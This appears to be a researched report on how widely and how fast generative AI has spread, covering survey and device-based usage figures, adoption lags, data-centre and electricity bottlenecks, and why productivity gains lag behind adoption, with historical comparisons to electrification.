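Microsoft estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent in the second half of 2025. That is more than 900 million people. The share was 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 27.5 percent across the richer countries Microsoft groups as the Global North, and 15.4 percent in the Global South. If Microsoft's method undercounts other countries as it seems to undercount the United States, the true world share is higher.

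The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives a much larger number. Its chapter on the economy opens by stating that generative AI reached close to 53 percent "population-level adoption" within three years. The list of highlights repeats the figure without naming a country, then compares countries and puts the United States at 28.3 percent. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the institute's own summary, does the same. A reader could easily conclude that 53 percent of the world uses AI and that Americans lag far behind.

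The 53 percent figure is for the United States. The chart behind it lists as its source a Harvard project, which Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home* describes as a series of nationally representative surveys based on the Real-Time Population Survey. These are the surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming. According to a note on the chart, the data cover ages 18 to 64, and each year's surveys are pooled. The four quarterly figures for 2025 in the table above average 52.6 percent, which rounds to 53.

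The 53 percent and 28.3 percent figures both describe working-age Americans in 2025. The first comes from a survey and the second from Microsoft's device data. Microsoft's estimate for the world at the time was 16.3 percent, less than a third of the 53 percent that readers may mistake for a world share.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

Economists have compared many countries over a long period to study whether technologies in general arrive sooner than they used to, which user counts for a few American products can't show. The standard method comes from Comin and Hobijn. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended it to separate when a technology arrives from how much people use it.

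They start from how much of a technology each country has, for example the number of telephone lines, in logarithms. Plotted against time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some are further to the right and some are lower. A curve further to the right means that the technology arrived later, and the size of the shift is the adoption lag. A lower curve means that the country uses the technology less even after it has arrived. In a simplified form the curve is

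log of use = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The term β₁ moves the whole curve up or down and captures intensity of use.

Researchers can tell the two shifts apart because only a late arrival changes how fast use grows. Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1940. By 1950 the first country has had it for 40 years and the second for 10. Over the next decade, with β₃ equal to 1 and leaving aside the shared trend, use grows by a quarter in the first country (from 40 to 50) and doubles in the second (from 10 to 20). If a third country also got the technology in 1910 but used half as much as the first, its curve would be lower, but its use would still grow by a quarter. Researchers can therefore estimate an arrival date even when nobody recorded it.

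Comin and Mestieri found an average adoption lag of 42 years across 25 technologies and 139 countries. Lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so the gap in arrival times narrowed. But the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened, and non-Western countries on average used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones.

The study by Fink and colleagues for the World Intellectual Property Organization adds electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks, for a total of 31 technologies. AI is not among them. The average lag is 41 years. Electricity took 49 years on average to reach a country, cars 39, PCs 14 and the internet 6. Developing economies use a technology 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. (This 53 percent has nothing to do with Stanford's.)

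According to the study's summary, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The decline is clear, but the 15-year figure is hard to match with the detailed results, which include only two technologies from after 2000, 3G with an average lag of 7 years and 4G with 2. The average for all technologies invented from 1950 on is about 17 years, so the 15-year figure probably covers more than the technologies invented after 2000.

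The shortest lags are also based on an unusual measure. For mobile networks, the data include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The average lag of 2 years for 4G therefore reflects how quickly operators put up masts, and the finding that developing economies "use" 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones is also about coverage. The estimates for single countries are also rough. Only 57 percent of the technology-country pairs gave results that the researchers considered plausible and precise, and they accepted arrival dates up to ten years before the invention.

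Measured from 2022, AI's adoption lag would be close to zero in many countries, and at least as short as 4G's, because people with an internet connection could open ChatGPT within days or months of its launch. The gap in use between rich and poor countries looks more like that of earlier technologies. Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI in the Global South is 56 percent of its estimate for the North. It was 57 percent in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. These figures compare shares of people, while Fink and colleagues' 53 percent measures intensity of use, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But AI's quick availability has so far not closed the gap in use.

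### Whether AI is the fastest-adopted technology

Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, calls the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented". This is right on the usual American comparison, because no other technology in the table above reached half of the population measured within three years of its first mass-market product. The claim is weaker if the years are counted from a different starting date.

| Starting date for AI | What happened | Years until half of US working-age adults used generative AI |
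|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | 2.4 |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside developers | 4.8 |
| Autumn 2012 | a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 12.5 |
| Summer 1956 | a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name | 69 |

Measured from 2020, AI has still spread slightly faster than the smartphone and the internet did. Measured from 2012, it has spread more slowly than both of them and television. Measured from 1956, it has spread about as slowly as the telephone.

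The later dates are fairer, because if we count AI's years from a research result, we should count the other technologies' years from one too. Philo Farnsworth demonstrated electronic television in 1927, 27 years before half of American homes had a set. Fink and colleagues date the internet to 1983, some 18 years before half of Americans used it. Compared with those spans, AI's 12.5 years is again fast.

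The second reason is that the early start dates are for AI as a whole, while the user counts cover only generative AI. Americans were using AI in spam filters, translation and voice assistants long before 2022, often without knowing it. Even now, six in ten US adults in Pew's survey read AI summaries in search results, more than say they use chatbots. Anyone who measures from 1956 or 2012 should also count users of those earlier tools, in which case AI passed 50% adoption years before ChatGPT existed.

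The definition of use makes at least as much difference as the date. In the Stanford lab's figures, only about a quarter of generative AI users, or about 15 percent of working-age adults, use it every day. Pew finds that about a quarter of all adults are daily users, perhaps because it asks how often people generally use chatbots, while Bick and colleagues count those who used AI on every day of the previous week. By either measure, well under half the population uses AI daily after more than three years. It is uncertain how AI would rank by daily use, because the government's questions about computers and the internet asked only for a yes or no.

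Price is the hardest difference to adjust for. The older statistics counted a home as having a television or a PC only after someone had paid for one, whereas a person can count as an AI user without paying anything. One study gives a rough idea of how a price would affect adoption. Researchers asked American users how much money they would accept to go without all generative AI for a month. Stanford HAI reports that the median answer in early 2026 was $11.40, while the average was $125 because some users named far larger sums. About 56 percent of adults were users at the time, so only about 28 percent of adults valued a month of AI at more than $11.40. If everyone had to pay the $20 a month that a standard ChatGPT subscription costs, AI's adoption share would probably be below 28 percent, and television, which had reached 65 percent of homes nine years after the war, might well have spread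 faster.

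## What let AI spread quickly, and which physical limits remain

When ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, its first users already had everything they needed to use it: electricity, a broadband or mobile connection, a phone or computer with a web browser, and an email address. When OpenAI began charging for a better version the following February, customers paid with the bank cards they already used online. App stores mattered only later, when the iPhone app came out in May 2023. The data centres also existed already, and OpenAI rented computing from Microsoft, which had built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips by 2020. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

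A family that wanted electric light in 1920 needed a power station nearby, a line down the street, a connection to the house and an electrician to wire it. A telephone needed its own pair of copper wires to an exchange. Suppliers had to repeat much of this work for every new customer, so they started where customers lived close together. In 1935 only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because a mile of rural line could cost $2,000 and serve only a handful of homes. Raising that share above 90 percent took a federal lending programme and roughly two decades.

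AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on existing networks, and other products that start with those networks in place can spread even faster. Meta's social network Threads, which let people sign in with their Instagram accounts, gained 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users. But many people who tried Threads stopped using it within weeks, while ChatGPT kept growing, so existing infrastructure can explain why so many people tried ChatGPT but not why they kept using it.

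### Where the connection is missing

About a quarter of the world's people are still offline. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't. The often-quoted figure of one-third offline dates from 2024. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries.

Using Microsoft's device data, Misra and colleagues at the company found that AI use is rare in poorly connected countries but common among the people there who are online. We would expect this pattern if AI spread quickly because the infrastructure was already there. In the 15 least-connected economies with usable data, 9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 17 percent across all 111 economies in the comparison. Among people with internet access, the figure was 23 percent in those 15 economies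 and 20 percent in the others. Counting only people with internet access raises the share from 12 to 34 percent in Zambia and from 10 to 33 percent in Pakistan.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is access, not lack of demand. The direction of this finding is believable, but their method exaggerates its size. When they adjust for device ownership, they set a minimum share of 10 percent. This raises the estimates for the poorest countries, and dividing by a small online population then magnifies the error. Their full table puts AI use among connected people at 55 percent in Burundi, higher than in France. Burundi was not one of the 15 countries, because its estimate is only a regional average, but the same division produced the figures for Zambia and Pakistan. People who are already online in a poor country are also likely to be richer and better educated than those who aren't,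 so people who come online later may not take up AI at the same rate.

A rough calculation from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) suggests that internet access accounts for about half of the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South. In the North, 90.1 percent of people are online and 27.5 percent use AI. In the South, 65.7 percent are online and 15.4 percent use AI, so AI users equal about 23 percent of the people online. If the South had as much internet access as the North and that ratio held, about 21 percent of its people would use AI, closing nearly 6 points of the 12-point gap.

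The other half must come from things such as income, skills and language. Almost everyone in South Korea was already online by mid-2025, when 26 percent of its working-age people used AI. That share had risen to 40.6 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告* (2026), a report on Microsoft's latest figures by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Microsoft links the earlier part of this rise to models that were much better at Korean. ITU finds that 97 percent of people already live within reach of at least a 3G signal, so the remaining problem is not mainly a lack of masts. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income.

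A country can also have many AI users without running the models itself. The United States and China together hold 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, yet the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway have the largest shares of people using AI. A power station, by contrast, must be wired to its customers.

### What it takes to add capacity

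New users need no new equipment at home, but running the model for them takes chips, data centres and electricity. Chip factories take two to four years to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Processors then go through advanced packaging, which places them beside stacks of very fast memory so that data travels only a short distance. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which needs its own cooling, transformers, a grid connection and enough power stations to supply it.

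| Step | Approximate lead time for new capacity |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | up to 1 year |
| Advanced packaging | 1 to 2 years |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |
| Data-centre construction | 2 to 3 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 7 years in the busiest areas |
| New transmission line | 4 to 8 years |

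*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives the times for memory, transformers and turbines. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives the time for construction. The agency published the range for transmission lines in advanced economies in 2025. In 2024, Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, told developers of large data centres to expect the seven-year wait. The times for cooling, packaging and chip factories are rough estimates based on recent projects.

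For data centres that need a new transmission line, the line is the slowest step in late 2026. Most of the other steps can happen at the same time, so the line sets the opening date. If the building takes two years, the transformers three and the line six, the data centre opens in year six, even if the building is finished a year early.

Developers can generate their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection, but they then have to wait for turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power at data centres, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction when *The IEA Weighs in* appeared. Manufacturers of turbines, transformers and memory are mostly expanding existing factories instead of building new ones, which is reasonable because a factory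 started now might open after the boom has ended.

Chips are also scarce. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors, began in the months before the IEA's report, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

A company with money and a suitable site can sometimes move much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 graphics chips running in Memphis in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and running portable gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Long lead times also delay growth without necessarily reducing its rate, because the capacity that opens this year was ordered years ago. According to the IEA's satellite tracking, the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, doubling about every 11 months. Shortages appear when demand exceeds what companies ordered years earlier.

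### Electricity use and its forecasts

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. That was about 1.7 percent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world consumed, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly double the 2025 figure, which implies growth of 14 percent a year.

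This forecast has hardly changed since April 2025, when it was 945 terawatt-hours, although companies have greatly increased their spending since then. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, attributes this to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains that are holding back near-term growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple by 2030, which means growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. An earlier IEA analysis found that grid constraints could delay around 20 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030.

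Epoch AI is more optimistic. In a 2025 study for Google DeepMind (described in Epoch AI, 2026), it examined whether power, chips or data would stop developers from scaling up training at the current pace until 2030, and concluded that they could probably overcome each obstacle. This is compatible with the IEA's forecast, which covers the electricity use of all the world's data centres. Epoch AI looked at the largest training runs, which a few rich companies can keep enlarging by taking a bigger share of a slowly growing total. But it reached its conclusion before the memory shortage developed.

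### Spending compared with railways, electrification and fibre

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly on data centres. In its 2026 report, the IEA expected this spending to rise 75 percent that year, to about $700 billion. Five companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. By October, the 2026 plans that Fortune listed for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totalled as much as $740 billion. Some commitments run well beyond a single year, such as the $130 billion of leases reported in The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026).

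| Build-out | Year | Approximate share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7% |
| US electric utilities | mid-1920s | 1% |
| US telecommunications, including fibre | 2000 | 1.2% |
| Largest US technology companies | 2025 | 1.3% |
| Largest US technology companies | 2026, planned | 2.2% |

These shares are rough and cover different things. The last two rows overstate AI's share of the American economy because they include the technology companies' spending in other countries and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But they also leave out smaller AI companies. The figure for electric utilities excludes the wiring and motors that households and factories bought. Even so, relative to the economy, the current build-out is clearly larger than the fibre boom and far smaller than Britain's railway mania.

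AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than rails and fibre, which last for decades. Companies typically expect a server to be useful for about five or six years. Keeping $100 billion of equipment in service costs about $20 billion a year if it lasts five years and $4 billion if it lasts 25. When the telecommunications boom collapsed after 2000, investors lost heavily, but the fibre stayed in the ground, and people later used some of it to reach ChatGPT. If AI spending collapsed, the buildings and power lines would keep much of their value, but the chips would lose theirs within a few years.

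### What companies do when capacity runs short

Simple uses of AI need very little of this capacity. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with an AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres already consume. The energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling at least tenfold a year. But generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If one query in a hundred became an agent task that used 1,000 times the energy, the average query would use about 11 times as much, cancelling a tenfold gain in efficiency.

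Physical limits restrict how much people use AI far more than how many people use it. A company short of computing power can cap messages, raise prices or send people to a smaller model, and everyone it limits in this way still counts as a user. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT for about a month because demand had exceeded its capacity. In March 2025 its new image generator became so popular that, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, it overloaded the company's graphics chips. OpenAI limited how many images people could make and delayed access for free users.

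Data centres can wait years for electricity, much longer than the days or weeks that OpenAI's shortages lasted. In 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the developer Digital Realty applied to build a data centre in Santa Clara, California. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the building stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply enough electricity. The utility expected to finish upgrading its network in 2028.

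## Why wide use does not yet mean deep economic change

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Output per hour of factory work had risen by only 28 percent in the previous twenty years, but it rose by 72 percent in the next ten. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth. The same question now arises for AI, because most working-age Americans use it but productivity is growing at about its usual rate.

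### From one shaft to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried power from this shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the long shaft. Every shaft turned all day even if few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electricity changed this arrangement. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could stop one group while the others ran, which typically cut coal use by 20 to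 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

The large gains came with unit drive, which put a motor on each machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive and usually cost somewhat more to install. But managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could travel where the shafts had been. An engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. He was summarizing reports from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

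The table uses Devine's figures, with both productivity measures set to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine used engineers' debates, machine designs and the electricity supply to infer that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War.

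David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that many factory owners just added electric motors to their existing equipment because replacing a plant that still worked was usually unprofitable. The full benefit required new single-storey buildings laid out around the flow of materials, as well as new machines. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Cheap power from utilities arrived around 1914 to 1917, and an investment boom in the 1920s finally gave many firms a reason to build.

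Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, after inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had to get more out of each worker. Assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but higher wages affected all of those industries too. Other technologies therefore need not take the forty years that passed between the first factory motors and the surge.

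### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even make productivity look worse for a while. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that a general-purpose technology needs investments that national accounts mostly miss, such as training and redesigned procedures. Statisticians count the hours workers spend on this work but not the assets it creates.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year. For two years, 10 of them stop producing units and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods raise output per worker by 15 percent.

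| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output including the hidden asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1, although the firm is producing as much as before if we count the new methods at cost. In year 3, measured productivity jumps by 28 percent, while the true increase in output is 15 percent. Even 15 percent overstates the gain in efficiency, because part of it is the return on two years of investment. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

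Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a dollar of computers goes with three dollars of extra market value, for example, the other two plausibly reflect the accompanying training and reorganisation, and the cost of installing things quickly. In the 2021 version of their paper, they calculate that counting the intangible assets tied to computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. They had found the effect of AI small but growing in 2018.

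The method is weak for AI in 2026 because investors may be overpaying for AI companies, in which case it would count their optimism as real assets. Disappointing productivity figures alone also don't show whether a firm is preparing for large gains or has wasted its money.

### How deeply firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18 percent said yes at the end of 2025. The share had reached 25.0 percent by November 1, 2026, according to the consultant Kent Applied's table of the survey results, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

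Changes in the survey question make the longer trend harder to interpret. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. When it asked about use in any business function instead, the share jumped to about 17 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes a second change. Because of an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent with the new wording before rising again, so the new wording probably had only a small effect.

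Other counts are much higher:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | end of 2025 | US firms using AI, each counted equally | 18% |
| Census survey | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | the same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov 2025 | US labour force working at firms that use AI | 78% |
| Executive survey in four countries | early 2026 | firms using AI | 69% |
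| Business spending data from Ramp | Sep 2026 | US businesses paying for AI | over half |

The weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and the 78 percent from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The 69 percent comes from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, and the last figure from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Much of the gap arises because most firms are tiny and large ones use AI more. In the six Census surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Allen thinks differences in who answers and what each survey counts matter most, though wording and a wish to look modern may contribute. Ramp provides payment cards to businesses, and its customers aren't a representative sample.

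Use is still shallow within the firms that have adopted AI. In the Census data, 57 percent of these firms use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey lists. More than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but executives average only 1.5 hours a week, about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that US workers used generative AI in 5.7 percent of all work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent nine months earlier. Most people who use it still don't use it every day.

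Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. In Census Bureau data reported in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7 percent of firms also said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months.

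According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the average since 1947. AI may still have contributed to that growth. If workers use AI in 6 percent of their hours and get 30 percent more done in those hours, total output per hour rises by 1.8 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.6 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move productivity. But the official figure rules out an economy-wide surge like the one in factories in the 1920s.

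### More code, but few more releases

Software developers took up AI early, and their tools record each stage of the work, so researchers can see at which stage a gain shrinks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

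Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

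where X is the amount of code, H is human effort and both start at 1. Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. Further gains have to come from more human effort or from AI taking over the human stages.

Consumers have not used more software either. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 across the four marketplaces in the study, though one of them saw little change. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) also reports that new software packages released after ChatGPT's launch averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 in 2014. The average had already reached 10 in 2019, so AI does not explain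 the whole increase. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may well have helped more.

Results from inside one company are more encouraging. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The firm measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there. Each developer's output rose by about 12 percent on average when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not increase.

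However, the load on each reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment while automated tools took over much of the checking. The gain was also mostly in newer codebases, with almost none in old ones. Similarly, factory owners in the 1910s could easily add a motor but had to build a new plant to get the full benefit. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited AI use. Pull requests are also only a rough measure of useful work.

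### The case for decades

Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive, even if the models improve quickly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they aren't predicting small effects.

The argument depends on separating invention, application and diffusion, because different things limit the speed of each. Researchers can improve a model in months. Turning it into a dependable product takes longer, since a model that scores well on a test may fail in ordinary use. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had looked accurate to its maker but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Diffusion is slowest, because people must learn new habits, organisations must change their procedures,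 and laws may have to change. Companies also discover many of the problems only by using the product, so they can't do all of this work in advance.

The evidence on firms mostly fits this account so far. Many firms use AI, but most use it in limited ways, and the gains shrink when work passes through steps that people still do. But four years after ChatGPT's launch, we would expect much the same evidence whether deep change takes ten years or forty.

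### Whether AI can do the reorganising

AI agents can do some of the work of reorganizing a business around AI, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. An agent can write the software that connects two old systems, move records from one to the other, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. If agents do a growing part of this work, reorganization, the slowest step of past transitions, could speed up as the models improve.

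Some of the software evidence supports this. Demirer and colleagues find that line-completion tools helped only with writing code, while agents also affect later stages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became a bottleneck and automated review expanded within months. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, but that is weak evidence that automated review is as good as human review. Ten months is also very short compared with the decades factories took.

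Revenue is a second argument, since customers rarely keep paying more for something useless. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Google's fastest annual growth after its revenue passed $1 billion a year was 2.2-fold, in 2004. This is good evidence of demand, but companies can pay for AI while working out how to use it, much as factory owners bought motors for years before they rebuilt their plants.

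Agents can't remove every delay. A hospital still has to decide who is responsible for a mistake, and managers have to agree to changes that may eliminate their own departments. David also noted in 1990 that information systems don't wear out as buildings do, so a company may never be forced to replace them. The case for a faster transition is therefore strongest for new firms and for work done entirely on computers, and weaker for hospitals, construction and government.

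The two views predict different results for several things that researchers already measure:

| Measure | Latest result | If change takes decades | If agents speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software releases compared with commits | +30% against +180% | the gap stays wide as tools improve | each new generation of tools narrows it |
| Gains in old collections of code | almost none | they wait for firms to replace the code | they catch up within a few years |
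| AI-using firms with AI in more than three functions | 43% | a slow rise | a large rise by about 2030 |
| Growth in US output per hour | 2.1% a year | little change for many years | faster growth, first in the industries that use AI most |

National productivity matters most, but it may be the last of the four measures to show which of the two views is right. If firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, the J-curve could keep measured growth low even during a fast transition. The other three measures don't have this problem, and surveys and software records could show them changing years earlier.

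## Whether technological change as a whole is accelerating

AI has improved and spread quickly while US productivity has grown at about its usual rate, so rapid progress in one technology doesn't mean that technological change as a whole is speeding up. People who say technological change is accelerating may mean that individual technologies improve at higher yearly rates than they used to, that new technologies arrive more often, or that output per worker grows faster. Any of these could be true without the others. For about half a century, the number of transistors on a chip grew by around 35 percent a year, while US output per hour grew by about 2 percent.

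Long-term cost records give little support to the idea that individual technologies improve at an accelerating rate. New technologies reach most countries sooner than they once did, but this doesn't show that people invent them more often.

### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that people use each generation of tools to build the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He estimated that this rate was doubling every decade. At that pace, the 21st century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil put the figure nearer 20,000 and expected the doublings to speed up.

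Some of his evidence came from computers. Across 49 machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. That acceleration has not lasted, at least for AI hardware. Gundlach and colleagues used a hardware cost that falls by a factor of 1.43 each year, which means speed per dollar doubles about every two years.

Kurzweil later supported the broader claim with a list of milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that get closer together over time. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled the list, explains its weaknesses in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He combined 302 events from 15 timelines into 28 milestones. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was a biology professor's class assignment. His method also treats all milestones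 as about equally important, so a shorter gap automatically counts as faster change. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised a similar objection in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), where he asks whether such trends just connect an arbitrary selection of dots.

The milestones do fit a simple formula almost perfectly, as Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found:

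milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29, one per century around 1829, and infinitely many in 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect infinite progress and thinks 2029 more likely marks a turning point, after which change slows down.

But Modis suggests that fading memory alone could explain the close fit. Each milestone in this series is roughly half as old as the one before it, as we would expect if people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If Modis is right, a historian who made such a list in 1900 might have predicted infinite progress in the early 20th century.

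Forecasts based on the list have also been poor. An exponential curve fitted to it predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018 and 2020, and one every six days by 2022. Modis prefers an S-curve, which puts the next milestone in 2033, but he has also made mistakes using S-curves. He thought American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent, but it later rose to about 90 percent.

### Output per person since 1500

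Economic growth is a better test because nobody has to choose the milestones, and it accelerated for centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by about 0.05 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.5 percent between 1820 and 1870, and 1.3 percent between 1870 and 1913. Growth slowed in the era of the two world wars, then reached 2.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973. The early figures are rough, but errors in them could hardly explain a rise this large.

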